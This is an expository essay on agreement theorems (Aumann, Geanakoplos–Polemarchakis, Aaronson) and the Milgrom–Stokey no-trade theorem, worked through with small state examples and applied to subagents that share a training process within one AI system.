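# Common priors, agreement theorems and no-trade results among subagents trained together

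## Subagents, priors and common knowledge

Two theorems from economics limit how far rational people can differ. In 1976 the game theorist Robert Aumann considered people who start from the same probabilities and correctly revise them in light of what each has seen. He proved that if the exact probabilities they now give to an event are common knowledge (everyone knows them, everyone knows that everyone knows them, and so on), those probabilities must be equal. In *Information, trade and common knowledge* (1982), Paul Milgrom and Nancy Stokey showed that, under similar assumptions, such people will not trade merely because they have received different information. The mathematics applies to any parties with beliefs and information, not only to separate people. Some researchers describe a single mind or machine as a collection of subagents, which are parts that can be described as having their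 own beliefs, information and aims. If one training process produced all the subagents, they may also share the starting probabilities that the theorems require. In that case the theorems would limit disagreement and betting among the subagents just as they do among people.

### One system described as several

The description belongs to agent foundations, the field that studies what it takes for a system to count as having beliefs and goals. In *Why Subagents?*, John Wentworth (2019) arrived at it by considering preferences that leave some pairs of options unranked. He imagined an agent that won't trade pepperoni pizza for mushroom, or mushroom for pepperoni. No utility function (a single scale that ranks every option) fits that behaviour, yet nobody can exploit the agent through a cycle of trades. A committee of two fits it exactly if one member wants pepperoni, the other wants mushroom,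 and either can veto a swap. Wentworth argued that any consistent preferences over finitely many options correspond to some committee of this kind, and he guessed that much human behaviour does too.

He later retracted part of this. In *Why Not Subagents?* (2023), he and David Lorell argued that the committee members can do better by agreeing in advance to a contract under which each gives up some vetoes with carefully chosen probabilities, and that this contract makes the committee a single utility maximiser. The argument works only if the members agree about which offers are likely to come. Wentworth and Lorell noted that members who disagree could bet with or insure one another, and that this might make the argument work in that case, but they did not work out the details. The 2019 essay had left out uncertainty entirely.

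Other writers start from uncertainty. Scott Garrabrant (2022), in *Tyranny of the Epistemic Majority*, described a Bayesian reasoner as a crowd of bettors who stake shares of the reasoner's confidence against each other. Lee, Kondor and Ngo (2025), in *Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks*, treat a neural network as a pool of subagents, each a probability distribution over outcomes with a measure of welfare attached. For most of their results, a subagent's welfare is the logarithm of the probability it gave to what happened, the quantity that standard language model training increases. A subagent therefore favours whatever it expects. On a yes-or-no question, this gives two subagents with different beliefs strictly opposed interests. Combining their beliefs by the logarithmic rule that Lee and colleagues use, whatever the weights, cannot make one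 better off without making the other worse off. With three or more outcomes, it sometimes can. This measure of welfare fits the training objective well, but it removes the distinction between wanting something and expecting it, which the economic theorems need.

It is uncertain how literally to take any of this. Richard Ngo, one of the most active proponents of the picture, conceded in *Coalitional agency* that it is speculative to credit subagents with situational awareness, meaning some grasp of what they are and what surrounds them. *Hierarchical Agency* says that the theory lacks a good formalism in which the whole and its parts are the same type of object. The case for describing a system as subagents is strongest when the parts are plainly separate, as when several copies of one model each read a different portion of a task. It is much weaker for competing tendencies inside one network,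 because an observer has to decide what counts as a part before asking what that part believes.

### Aims, information and priors

Suppose a system has 100 units of compute and two subagents, A and B, that control 50 each. A new method for the system's main task will either work or fail. Each subagent can spend its share as it likes, or bet some of it against the other on whether the method will work.

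A and B might come into conflict because their aims differ. If A wants the compute for proofs and B wants it for simulations, they will compete for the 100 units even if they agree on every probability. They might also differ in private information, meaning that one has observed something the other has not, such as a pilot run of the method that only A watched. Or their priors might differ. A prior is the set of probabilities an agent assigns before it receives its private information. Even after reading exactly the same logs, A may be 60% confident in the method and B only 40%, because they began with different views about how often new methods succeed.

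Subagents can remove a difference in information by telling each other what they saw, but a difference in priors remains even after they have shared everything. A difference in aims is not a mistake, and it can make an exchange worthwhile for both sides. *No-Betting-Pareto Dominance* (Gilboa, Samuelson and Schmeidler, 2014) distinguishes trade based on tastes from trade based on beliefs. Most people accept that voluntary trade between parties with different tastes is desirable, it argues, because tastes cannot be wrong. But when people trade because their beliefs are incompatible, at least one of them may well be mistaken.

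A speculative bet is a trade that the parties make only because they assign different probabilities, with no gain from insurance or from different needs. Insurance can motivate a trade even between parties who agree on every probability. If A would need extra compute only when the method fails, because it would have to fall back on something slower, A might give B something in return for a promise of help in that event, and both could want the deal. To exclude such motives, let every unit of compute be worth the same to each subagent whether or not the method works. The total is fixed, so under any probabilities that A and B share, no contract can raise what one expects without lowering what the other expects. Any desire to bet must then come from a difference in probabilities. Milgrom and Stokey began from a similar position. Private information will generally leave traders with different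 posteriors even if their priors were identical, and one might expect that difference to lead to trade.

Shared training might give subagents a common prior, meaning a single probability distribution from which every subagent's later probabilities follow by Bayes' rule. It doesn't guarantee that they share aims, and it cannot stop them from seeing different things once they are at work. The question is whether training does produce a common prior, and whether that is enough to prevent speculative bets within the system.

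### Five states

Economists model private information with a list of states, each a complete description of how things might be on the points that matter. This example has five. The system has either a fast form of the method or a slow, exhaustive one, and neither subagent knows at first which it is. Either form may work or fail, which gives four states. A learns the speed by watching the pilot run. B runs a checker that issues a certificate if the method is slow and works, and otherwise returns nothing. In the fifth state the pilot crashes, which both subagents see and which means that the method fails. The common prior gives each state a probability of one fifth.

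| State | Pilot run | Method | Certificate | A's probability that it works | B's probability that it works |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | fast | works | no | 1/2 | 1/3 |
| 2 | fast | fails | no | 1/2 | 1/3 |
| 3 | slow | fails | no | 1/2 | 1/3 |
| 4 | slow | works | yes | 1/2 | 1 |
| 5 | crash | fails | no | 0 | 0 |

An event is a set of states. The event "the method works" is {1, 4}, which has a prior probability of 2/5. A subagent's information partition divides the states into cells, and the subagent knows only which cell contains the true state. A's cells are {1, 2} (fast), {3, 4} (slow) and {5} (crash). B's are {1, 2, 3} (no certificate), {4} (certificate) and {5} (crash).

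The last two columns hold posteriors, the probabilities a subagent has after updating its prior on its information. By Bayes' rule, the posterior of an event is the prior probability of the part of the event inside the subagent's cell, divided by the prior probability of the whole cell. If A sees a fast pilot, its cell is {1, 2}, where the method works only in state 1, and the posterior is (1/5) ÷ (2/5) = 1/2. If B gets no certificate, its cell is {1, 2, 3}, and the posterior is (1/5) ÷ (3/5) = 1/3. In state 1, A is at 50% and B at 33%, although they share a prior and neither has made an error. The gap comes only from their different information, which fits Aumann's gloss on the common prior, quoted in Harvey Lederman's *People with Common Priors Can Agree to Disagree*, that "differences in probabilities should reflect differences in information only".

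Correct updating can still lead away from the truth. In state 2 the method fails, yet the fast pilot raises A's probability from 40% to 50%. *Agreeing to Disagree* (Giacomo Bonanno and Klaus Nehring, 1997), a survey of the literature that grew out of Aumann's theorem, gives a starker example in which a scientist's confidence in a false proposition rises from 75% to 86% after an informative experiment.

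### What everyone knows and what is common knowledge

A subagent knows an event at a given state if its whole cell there lies inside the event, so that the event holds in every state it cannot rule out. An event is mutual knowledge if every subagent knows it. It is common knowledge if everyone also knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Knowledge* (2001) gives an example in which every student arrives at a class knowing that the instructor will be late, but each thinks that she alone knows. The lateness is then mutual knowledge, and it becomes common knowledge once a student mentions it aloud.

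Aumann showed that an event is common knowledge at a state exactly when it contains the cell of the meet to which that state belongs, so we don't have to check infinitely many levels of knowledge one at a time. The meet of the partitions, also called their finest common coarsening, is the most detailed partition whose cells are each a union of A's cells and also a union of B's cells. To find the cell that contains state 1, we start there and keep adding states that somebody could confuse with one already included. In state 1, A cannot rule out state 2. In state 2, B cannot rule out state 3. In state 3, A cannot rule out state 4. Nobody in any of these four states thinks state 5 possible, so the process stops, and the meet is {1, 2, 3, 4}, {5}. Each step adds one more layer of "A thinks it possible that B thinks it possible", so if an event is false at any state in the chain, somebody fails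 to know it at some level. *Common p-Belief with Plausibility Measures* (2025) gives an equivalent version in terms of self-evident events, which are events that everyone knows whenever they occur. An event is common knowledge if some self-evident event is true and implies it.

The event "the pilot did not crash" is {1, 2, 3, 4}. It contains the meet's cell at state 1, so it is common knowledge there. Among the runs that did not crash, the event "the checker issued no certificate" is {1, 2, 3}. It is not common knowledge in state 1, because state 4 is in the meet's cell but outside the event. A and B both know the event in state 1. B has read the result, and A saw a fast pilot and the checker certifies only slow methods. But B cannot rule out state 3, where A would have seen a slow pilot and could not rule out state 4, in which there is a certificate. B therefore does not know that A knows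 the event, so the chain of knowledge fails at the second level.

This event, {1, 2, 3}, is also the set of states in which B's posterior is 1/3. A's posterior is 1/2 in all four states of the cell, so its value is common knowledge. In state 1, then, each subagent knows both posteriors. It is also common knowledge that the two differ, since B's posterior is either 1/3 or 1 in every state of the cell. But it is not common knowledge that B's posterior is 1/3, because in state 4 it would be 1. Aumann's theorem applies only when both posteriors are common knowledge, so it does not rule out this disagreement.

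Extra levels of knowledge can change what people do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also recounts the barbecue problem, in which some diners have sauce on their faces and each can see every face but her own. Suppose two are messy. The cook announces that at least one diner is messy and says he will keep ringing a bell until the messy ones have wiped their faces. When nobody moves at the first ring, each messy diner can infer that the other also sees a messy face, which must be her own, so both wipe their faces at the second ring. Everyone already knew that somebody was messy, but without the announcement neither messy diner could have worked out that she was.

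The five-state model has some knowledge built into it. A does not know what the checker returned, but it knows that B has read the result and what each possible result would mean. Bonanno and Nehring explicitly assume that the nature of each party's private information is common knowledge, even though its content is not. The prior is usually assumed to be common knowledge too. Lederman separates the claim that rational agents update on a common prior from the stronger claim that they know, or commonly know, what that prior is, and he holds that a familiar motivation for common priors supports only the weaker claim. The gap between sharing a prior and knowing what it is is probably wider inside a trained system than between two economists, because training could give every part the same prior while leaving no part able to report that prior or what the others have been reading.

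### A bet on the method

In state 1, A gives the method a 50% chance of working, B gives it 33%, and each has 50 units of compute. Suppose someone proposes that A stake 4 units on success and B stake 6 on failure, with the winner taking all 10. If the method works, A ends with 56 units and B with 44. If it fails, A ends with 46 and B with 54. By their own posteriors, A expects (1/2 × 56) + (1/2 × 46) = 51 units and B expects (1/3 × 44) + (2/3 × 54) = 50⅔. Each prefers the bet to keeping its 50 units, and their expectations add up to 101⅔ units, though there are only 100.

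## Aumann's agreement theorem and how exchanged estimates converge

Both subagents like the bet because their posteriors differ, even though each knows the other's posterior. If the posteriors were common knowledge, they could not differ, which Aumann proves in a few lines.

### The theorem and its proof

Aumann (1976) proved that if two agents, A and B, have the same prior, and it is common knowledge at the true state that A's posterior for an event E is a and B's is b, then a = b. The only technical requirement is that the prior gives every cell of both agents' information partitions a positive probability, so that Bayes' rule always applies.

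For the proof, let M be the cell of the meet that contains the true state. An event is common knowledge only if it contains all of M, so A's posterior must equal a throughout M, and B's must equal b. M is a union of A's cells, which do not overlap. Call them P₁, …, Pₘ. In each of them, Bayes' rule gives

p(E ∩ Pⱼ) = a × p(Pⱼ).

Adding these equations over all the cells gives p(E ∩ M) = a × p(M). So a = p(E ∩ M) ÷ p(M), which is the prior probability of E given M. M is also a union of B's cells, so the same steps give b = p(E ∩ M) ÷ p(M), and therefore a = b.

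The probability of E given M is a weighted average of A's posteriors in the cells that make up M, and also of B's. If either one's posterior is the same in all of its cells, it must therefore equal the probability of E given M. In the five-state example, M is {1, 2, 3, 4}, and the method works in two of those four states, so the probability given M is 1/2. A's posterior is 1/2 in both of its cells. B's is 1/3 in {1, 2, 3} and 1 in {4}, which have weights 3/4 and 1/4, so the average is again 1/2. B's posterior could be common knowledge only if it were the same in both cells, and then it would have to be 1/2 like A's.

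The same proof works for the expected value of any quantity, such as the units of compute that a bet will yield. Bonanno and Nehring also report the stronger result that it cannot be common knowledge that one agent's expectation is at least some number while the other's is below it.

Another extension does without probabilities. In work from the 1980s that the same survey describes, Cave and Bacharach replaced Bayes' rule with any shared rule for turning information into action that satisfies the sure-thing principle: if you would do the same thing whichever of several exclusive facts you learned, you should do it when you know only that one of them holds. In the standard illustration, two detectives from the same police school, who would draw the same conclusions from the same clues, work separately on one murder. On the night before the arrest, they tell each other only whom they plan to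 arrest. If the plans are then common knowledge, they must be plans to arrest the same person. Subagents trained together resemble the detectives, whose school gave them a common way of responding to evidence.

The result is less general than it looks. Moses and Nachum (1990) gave an example with three suspects, A, B and C. A detective who has cleared exactly one of them arrests whichever of the other two comes first in the alphabet, and a detective who has cleared nobody makes no arrest. Columbo has cleared C, so he plans to arrest A. Maigret has no clues, so he plans no arrest. Hearing Columbo's plan does not help Maigret, because Columbo would also have chosen A if he had cleared B. The two therefore still disagree, even though the rule satisfies the principle as just stated. Moses and Nachum pointed out that Bacharach's formal version is stronger, because it requires the rule to behave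 consistently even on information that nobody could actually have. This is a demanding requirement for a trained system, because its behaviour on inputs it never meets is largely an accident of training.

### What the theorem does not claim

Agents whose posteriors are common knowledge, and therefore equal, may still have quite different evidence for them. The shared posterior may also be far from the truth, and from what the agents would believe if they pooled their evidence.

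For some events, agents cannot have common knowledge of a shared posterior strictly between 0 and 1. *Agreeing to agree* (Lehrer and Samet, 2011) gives the example of two firms that each know only whether they themselves are profitable. The event is that the first firm is losing money and the second is not. Whenever the first firm is profitable, it is certain that the event is false, so the only shared posterior that could be common knowledge across all four states is 0, whatever the prior. A posterior strictly between 0 and 1 can be common knowledge only if it is also common knowledge that neither agent can tell whether the event occurred.

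The proof assumes that the agents share a prior and that their posteriors are common knowledge. If the priors differ, or the posteriors are only nearly common knowledge, the conclusion weakens by an amount that can be calculated. The theorem also does not describe how the posteriors become common knowledge.

### Announcing estimates in turn

*We Can't Disagree Forever* (Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis, 1982) shows that two agents with a common prior can reach agreement by stating their posteriors in turn, each revising after hearing the other. If their information partitions are finite, the posteriors always converge to a common value, and the agents don't have to describe their evidence.

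Take nine equally likely states. A's cells are {1, 2, 3}, {4, 5, 6} and {7, 8, 9}, and B's are {1, 2, 3, 4}, {5, 6, 7, 8} and {9}. The event is {3, 4} and the true state is 1, so the event is false. One of the three states in A's cell belongs to the event, so A's posterior is 1/3. Two of the four states in B's cell do, so B's posterior is 1/2.

Each agent already knows the other's posterior. Every state that A thinks possible lies in B's first cell, where B's posterior is 1/2. B cannot tell whether A's cell is {1, 2, 3} or {4, 5, 6}, but A's posterior is 1/3 in both. Neither posterior is common knowledge, though, because the meet of their partitions has a single cell containing all nine states. A announces its posterior first.

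| Announcement | States that remain possible to an outside listener | A's cell afterwards | B's cell afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: 1/3 | 1 to 6 | {1, 2, 3} | {1, 2, 3, 4} |
| B: 1/2 | 1 to 4 | {1, 2, 3} | {1, 2, 3, 4} |
| A: 1/3 | 1 to 3 | {1, 2, 3} | {1, 2, 3} |
| B: 1/3 | 1 to 3 | {1, 2, 3} | {1, 2, 3} |

The first announcement excludes states 7 to 9, where A would have said 0. This changes nothing for B in state 1. If the state had been 5 or 6, B could now have excluded 7 and 8, and its posterior would have been 0. So when B says 1/2, it publicly excludes 5 and 6. In state 4, A's cell would have been {4, 5, 6}, so A could then have worked out the state and announced 1. A instead says 1/3 again, which excludes state 4, and B moves to 1/3 even though A has only repeated its first announcement.

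The five-state example runs similarly. In state 1, A says 1/2, and B, with no certificate, says 1/3. If the pilot had been slow, A would now know that the method fails, so when A says 1/2 again, B learns that the pilot was fast and also moves to 1/2. At that posterior, B expects only 49 units from the bet that opened this discussion, so it prefers to keep its 50.

*Common Knowledge and Aumann's Agreement Theorem* (Aaronson, 2015) explains why the exchange has to end. Each informative announcement splits at least one cell of the listener's partition, and split cells never rejoin because a Bayesian agent does not forget. In the nine-state example, each agent starts with three cells and cannot end with more than nine. Once further announcements split no cells, each agent can predict what the other will say. Their posteriors are then common knowledge, so they are equal by Aumann's theorem.

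Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis showed that for any number n there is an example in which two agents repeat the same conflicting posteriors for n − 1 steps and then agree at step n. Someone reading the transcript would see two stubborn agents and no sign that they were about to agree, although each repetition was ruling out states.

The agreed value can also be further from the truth than the prior, because exchanging estimates passes on misleading evidence along with the rest. In the nine-state example, the event is false, but its probability rises from a prior of 2/9 to an agreed posterior of 1/3. In Bonanno and Nehring's example, one scientist's experiment raises her confidence in a false proposition from 75% to 86%, while her colleague's confidence after a different experiment is 71%. After exchanging these numbers, they report 78% and 88%, and they finally agree on 78%.

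Conversations between Bayesians with a common prior follow an unusual pattern that an observer can check for. Suppose that A thinks there is a 90% chance that somebody will build useful quantum computers by 2050, and B thinks there is a 5% chance. After A states its estimate, A should expect B's reply to be 90% on average, not the 10% or 15% that most people would guess, because A's expectation of any better-informed estimate must equal A's own current one. So if a log of conversations between subagents shows that B's replies reliably stay on B's side of whatever A has just said, then the subagents either lack a common prior or are not updating on it correctly, though the log alone would not show which.

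### Agreement without pooling

In the nine-state example, the agents end up knowing what they would have known if they had described their cells to each other, which is only that the state is 1, 2 or 3. Exchanging posteriors doesn't always reveal as much as exchanging the information behind them. Suppose two subagents each see one fair random bit, independent of the other's, and the event is that the bits match. Whatever A sees, the chance that B's bit is the same is 1/2, and the same holds for B. Both posteriors are 1/2 in all four states, so they are common knowledge from the start and announcing them changes nothing. If the subagents had exchanged their bits instead, they would have known whether the event was true.

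Correlated bits make the agreement look better informed than it is. If each matching pair has probability 0.4 and each mismatched pair 0.1, both subagents put the probability of a match at 80%. Exchanging estimates doesn't change this, even though their two bits together would settle the question. Lehrer and Samet give the general formula, using the example of two firms that each know their own results and consider whether they are in the same financial situation.

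Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis proved that such cases are rare. With probability 1, their process takes the agents in one step to the posterior they would have reached by sharing their information directly. A small change to the matching-bits example suggests why. Suppose the prior gives probability 0.27 to two ones, 0.25 to two zeros and 0.24 to each mismatch. A's posterior for a match is then 0.529 if its bit is one and 0.510 if its bit is zero. B can infer A's bit from this posterior and then knows whether the bits match.

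B can therefore infer A's evidence from A's estimate, but only if A computes its posterior exactly, reports it to enough decimal places, and shares with B a prior that B can recall just as exactly. If A rounds to the nearest tenth, it reports 0.5 in both cases, and B can't tell them apart. Real subagents report rounded numbers from approximate computation, so they probably often fail to pool their evidence.

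### When agreement does imply accuracy

*Agreement Implies Accuracy for Substitutable Signals* (Frongillo, Neyman and Waggoner, 2021) excludes the matching-bits problem by requiring the agents' signals to be substitutes. Under this condition, agents who agree are also accurate, meaning that their estimates are close to the pooled posterior, the one that follows from both agents' information together. Signals are substitutes if learning A's signal reduces your expected squared error at least as much when you don't know B's signal as when you do. The matching bits violate this condition because A's bit alone doesn't reduce the error, but it removes a squared error of 1/4 for someone who has already seen B's. Two subagents that read overlapping parts of one log hold something close to substitutes. If one reads a program and the other reads its specification, they hold complements, because neither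 document alone shows whether the program is correct.

The condition must hold in every rectangle, meaning whenever A's possible signals are restricted to one subset and B's to another. Frongillo and colleagues need this because every announcement restricts the signals in this way. They prove that if a quarter of the expected squared gap between the two estimates is at most ε, each estimate has an expected squared distance of at most 10ε^(1/3) from the pooled posterior.

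Roughly, the argument divides the range from 0 to 1 into short intervals, with the cut points chosen so that two nearly equal estimates usually fall in the same one. B can then usually guess which interval A's estimate is in, so being told would hardly change B's estimate. Someone who knew only the interval would gain little from learning A's full signal, because A's estimate must lie within the interval. By the substitutes condition, B would gain no more than that, so B's estimate is already close to the pooled posterior.

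The guarantee is weak in practice. A squared distance between probabilities can never exceed 1, so the bound is informative only when ε is below 0.001. To guarantee a typical error of 0.1, the bound requires ε to be at most one billionth, which means estimates that typically differ by about 0.00006. Actual accuracy may be much better than the bound. Slight violations of the substitutes condition do little harm, because a violation of size δ, on the measure that Frongillo and colleagues define, adds δ to the error. Under the condition, two agents also stay close once they are close, whereas without substitutes they may nearly agree for a long time and then disagree sharply at the next announcement.

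### What agreement costs

Aaronson's *The Complexity of Agreement* proves that two agents who take turns announcing their estimates of a quantity between 0 and 1 need at most 1/(δε²) messages before the estimates differ by at most ε with probability at least 1 − δ. For example, they need at most 1,000 messages to come within 0.1 of each other with probability 90%, whether they each hold ten bits of private information or ten billion. Aaronson had at first conjectured that the number of messages grows with the amount each agent knows, which would make agreement impractical for agents who know a great deal and explain why honest people go on disagreeing.

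The proof tracks the square of an agent's estimate, averaged over the prior. After A announces its estimate, B bases its next estimate on A's number and everything B knew before, so B's estimate refines A's. This refinement increases the average square by exactly the average squared gap between the two estimates. As long as the estimates differ by more than ε with probability at least δ, this average squared gap is more than δε², so each message adds more than δε² to the average square. Because estimates lie between 0 and 1, their average square cannot exceed 1, so there can be at most 1/(δε²) such messages.

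An exact estimate can have endless digits, so counting messages could understate how much the agents communicate. To address this, Aaronson introduced an imaginary listener who shares the prior and hears every message but has no private information. Each agent sends only "high", "medium" or "low", depending on how its estimate compares with the listener's. The number of messages is still of order 1/(δε²), although the constant in his proof is 3,072, which he did not try to reduce. For N agents who can talk only to their neighbours in a network, the number is of order Nd²/(δε²), where d is the largest number of steps between any two agents.

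Aaronson built questions on which agents who take turns stating their estimates need almost 1/ε² messages, while two short messages with deliberately added noise are enough. The best general lower bound he could prove was of order log(1/ε) bits, far below the known upper bound.

Computation is a bigger obstacle. A state described by n bits has 2ⁿ possible values, and a perfect Bayesian has to average over them. Aaronson let the agents estimate these averages by sampling states that fit what they know, and add random noise to their messages to hide small sampling errors. The resulting conversation is statistically almost indistinguishable from one between perfect Bayesians. The number of samples does not depend on n, but it grows exponentially in 1/(δ³ε⁶). At ε = δ = 0.1, that exponent is about a billion before any constants, and Aaronson called the procedure impractical.

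All of these probabilities come from the shared prior. If that prior is wrong, the theorem guarantees only that both agents expect to agree when the conversation begins. It doesn't bound how often they actually agree, which depends on the world.

### Agreement without a perfect shared prior

Since 2024, several papers have tried to keep Aaronson's short conversations while assuming less about the agents. *Barriers and Pathways to Human-AI Alignment* (Nayebi, 2025) drops the common prior and has N agents, human or artificial, try to agree on M questions at once, each with up to D possible states. Nayebi proved that communication of order MN²D + M³N⁷/(ε²δ²) is enough, and that some cases need at least order MN² log(1/ε). The first term of the upper bound grows with the number of states, which Aaronson's bound does not depend on. The second grows with the seventh power of the number of agents,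 so going from two subagents to ten multiplies it by about 78,000. In the 2026 version, *Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment*, Nayebi concludes from the lower bound that once there are enough agents or questions, no amount of computing power or rationality removes the communication overhead. The two bounds are far apart, and the communication a real group of subagents needs could fall anywhere between them.

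*Tractable Agreement Protocols* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2024) assumes no prior and instead requires each party to have a good track record. Two parties face a new question each day, exchange predictions until they are close, and then both learn the answer. Each party must satisfy conversation calibration, which means that its predictions are right on average given its own number and the number it has just heard. For example, on the days when A says 70% straight after B has said 40%, the event should happen 70% of the time. A perfect Bayesian with a correct prior satisfies this, and much simpler algorithms can too. The paper shows how to convert any predictive model into one that approximately satisfies it against any partner.

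If both parties meet the condition, then over enough days their predictions come within ε of each other in at most 1/(ε²δ) rounds on all but a fraction δ of the days. This matches Aaronson's bound. The argument uses squared error where his used the average square. Continued disagreement lowers the squared error, which cannot fall below zero, so the final predictions are also more accurate than either party's first ones. If the parties announce only which action they favour, they agree in at most 1/(εδ) rounds, meaning that each considers the other's choice within ε of the best. With more than two parties, it is enough for one party and each of the others to be calibrated with each other.

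Subagents would not need a common origin for this result to apply, but training or deployment would have to give them many similar questions and prompt feedback on the answers. Two subagents that argue once about whether a novel plan is safe, and never find out, have nothing to calibrate against. The guarantee also covers most days in a long series, so it gives little assurance about any single important day.

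None of this fixes the matching-bits problem, since two parties who always predict 1/2 are perfectly calibrated. *Collaborative Prediction* (Collina, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) addresses the problem with two conditions. The first strengthens the earlier requirement: on the days when any given pair of successive predictions occurs, no rule in a chosen class that uses a party's own information would have done better than that party. The second is a weak-learning condition: whenever some rule in a joint class, which uses both parties' information, beats a constant guess, some rule that uses only one party's information must also beat it, if only slightly. Under these conditions, the final predictions have a squared error as low as that of the best joint rule in hindsight, even though neither party sees the other's data.

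For Bayesians with a common and correct prior, the result holds whatever that prior is. Once they agree, they are at least as accurate as the best linear function of their combined information. In the matching bits example, that function is the constant 1/2, so the theorem guarantees nothing better than the uninformative estimate of 1/2 on which the subagents already agreed.

*Computationally Efficient Collaborative Communication Via Regularity-Based Coarsening* (2026) suggests that conditions of this kind are quite restrictive. It studies agents who take turns announcing which action they think is best. These agents can exchange arbitrarily many bits before agreeing, even on problems that a short, well-designed conversation could solve. The paper also proves that the substitutes condition and weak learning each imply that a constant amount of communication is enough to solve the problem,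 so the known guarantees of accurate agreement cover only problems of that kind.

The choice between announcing actions and announcing probabilities also matters, as Shi, Hussing and colleagues (2026), in *Narrowing the Collaboration Gap, Probably*, show with a small model. Three random bits b₁, b₂ and b₃ are each +1 or −1. A sees the first and third, B sees the second, and the probability that action 1 is correct is

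1/2 + 0.20·b₁ + 0.15·b₁b₂ + 0.10·b₁b₂b₃.

If the agents exchange probabilities, A's first number reveals b₁, B's reply reveals b₂, and A can then compute the exact answer. If they exchange only preferred actions, A's choice depends on b₁ alone. The term that B can add, 0.15, is too small to reverse a lead of 0.20, so B names the same action and neither agent changes its choice afterwards. They agree on the wrong action when b₂ is −1 and b₃ is +1, which happens a quarter of the time.

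Shi and colleagues then had language models solve mazes in pairs, with each model seeing a different view of the same maze. When the models wrote down their probabilities, they often did no better than when they named actions. The researchers modelled two distortions in these reports, which can be too confident or too timid and can lean towards whatever the other agent has just said. Correcting the reported probabilities against actual outcomes consistently improved joint decisions across the models they tested.

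## The Milgrom–Stokey no-trade theorem

In the five-state example, B gave up its bet on the method after A announced the same estimate twice. The subagents could have reached the same result without exchanging estimates, because a subagent's willingness to bet is evidence about what it has seen.

### Bets between risk-neutral subagents

A and B were risk-neutral when they considered that bet, meaning that each cared only about how many units of compute it could expect to hold. Let f be the amount that B will pay A, which may differ from state to state and is negative wherever A pays B. A wants the bet if A's expectation of f is positive, and B wants it if B's expectation of f is negative. Hellman, in *Almost Common Priors*, states the no-betting result in these terms: under a common prior, no f exists for which it is common knowledge that

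E_A(f) > 0 > E_B(f).

This follows from the averaging step in Aumann's proof. If A's expectations were positive and B's negative throughout the meet's cell, the average of f over that cell would be both positive and negative. The same argument works for any number of subagents whose gains and losses sum to zero. Conversely, subagents who can find no such bet must have posteriors that fit a common prior.

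Geanakoplos and Sebenius (1982), in *Don't Bet on It*, modelled how two parties might discover this by talking. If they share a prior, and what each might have observed is common knowledge, then discussing whether a bet is acceptable reveals enough to make it unacceptable. In the earlier bet of A's 4 units against B's 6, with state 1 again the true state, A first says yes. This excludes state 5, where A would know that the method fails. B says yes, which excludes state 4, where B would hold a certificate that the method works. A says yes again, which excludes state 3, because after B's answer A would have known from a slow pilot run that the method fails. B now knows that the pilot was fast, as it did after the exchange of estimates, and says no.

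### The general theorem

Milgrom and Stokey proved a more general result, which holds even when subagents dislike risk, have reasons to insure one another and, within limits, start from different priors.

Milgrom and Stokey split each state into two components. The first, θ, covers the payoff-relevant facts, such as whether the method works. The second, x, covers signals such as pilot logs and checker results, which matter only as possible evidence about θ. A subagent's initial holdings and how much it values a given holding can depend on θ but not on x. Every subagent's prior gives every combination of θ and x a positive probability. A θ-trade is a set of transfers that depend only on θ, like a bet on whether the method works. It is feasible if the transfers never add up to more than zero and leave nobody with negative holdings.

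The theorem has four conditions:

- Every subagent is weakly risk-averse, so it never prefers a gamble to receiving the gamble's average for certain.
- The starting allocation is ex ante Pareto-optimal relative to θ-trades. Before any private information arrives, no feasible θ-trade would make one subagent better off by its own prior without making another worse off.
- Beliefs are concordant, which means that all subagents give each signal the same probability given each payoff-relevant fact. In symbols, p₁(x | θ) = p₂(x | θ) = … = pₙ(x | θ) for every x and θ.
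- At the true state, it is common knowledge that a particular θ-trade is feasible and that every subagent likes it at least as much as not trading.

If all four hold, every subagent is indifferent between trading and not trading. If the subagents are also strictly risk-averse, meaning they always prefer getting a gamble's average payoff for certain to taking the gamble, they don't trade. The economist Milton Harris called this the Groucho Marx theorem, after the comedian's joke that he would never join a club that would have him as a member.

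### The proof

Morris (2009) explains in *Trade and Information* that an agent who is willing to trade throughout a common-knowledge event would also be willing to trade if that event were all it knew. The agents would then have the same information, and if they have nothing to gain from trade in that case, they have nothing to gain from it when they also have private information.

For the full proof, write eᵢ for what subagent i holds at the start, tᵢ for what the trade t gives it and Uᵢ for its utility. Each subagent's information at this point includes whatever it has inferred from prices or from how the others behave. Suppose that the conditions hold but that one subagent, j, strictly prefers the trade. Let M be the cell of the meet that contains the true state. The trade's acceptability is common knowledge, so it holds everywhere in M, and in each of subagent i's cells inside M

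Eᵢ[Uᵢ(θ, eᵢ + tᵢ) | cell] ≥ Eᵢ[Uᵢ(θ, eᵢ) | cell].

For j, the inequality is strict in the cell that contains the true state.

Let t* be a contract, made before anyone has private information, that carries out t if the state turns out to lie in M and does nothing otherwise. M is a union of cells for every subagent, so each subagent can average its inequalities over those cells, weighting them by its own prior. The averages show that, before anyone has private information, t* is at least as good as no trade for every subagent and strictly better for j.

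This does not yet contradict the second condition, because t* depends on the signals, through M, and the starting allocation has to be optimal only relative to θ-trades. Milgrom and Stokey therefore replace t* with its average given each fact. Since t depends only on θ, that average is

t**(θ) = t(θ) × p(M | θ),

the original transfer scaled down by the probability, given θ, that the signals put the state in M. Concordant beliefs give every subagent the same value for p(M | θ), so the scaled transfers still balance. Weak risk aversion ensures that no subagent minds receiving the average in place of the uncertain amount. So t** is a feasible θ-trade that would have been an improvement before any information arrived, which contradicts the assumption that the starting allocation was optimal.

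If all the subagents are strictly risk-averse and t is not zero, the contradiction arises even when no subagent strictly prefers t. Each subagent weakly prefers t** to no trade, so by strict risk aversion, any subagent whose holdings t** changes strictly prefers half of t** to no trade.

The proof never mentions how the subagents negotiate, so the result covers auctions, haggling and posted prices alike.

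### Why concordant beliefs are enough

A common prior always gives concordant beliefs, but subagents with concordant beliefs can still disagree about the facts. Suppose A gives the method a 60% chance of working and B gives it 40%. Each starts with 50 units and has logarithmic utility, so an extra unit is worth less to a subagent the more it already has. Before any evidence arrives, the two will bet. In a competitive market they reach even odds, and A ends up with 60 units if the method works and 40 if it fails, while B ends up with 40 if it works and 60 if it fails. An extra unit paid if the method works is then worth 0.6/60 = 0.01 to A, and an extra unit paid if it fails is worth 0.4/40 = 0.01. Both values are also 0.01 for B, so neither subagent wants to trade further.

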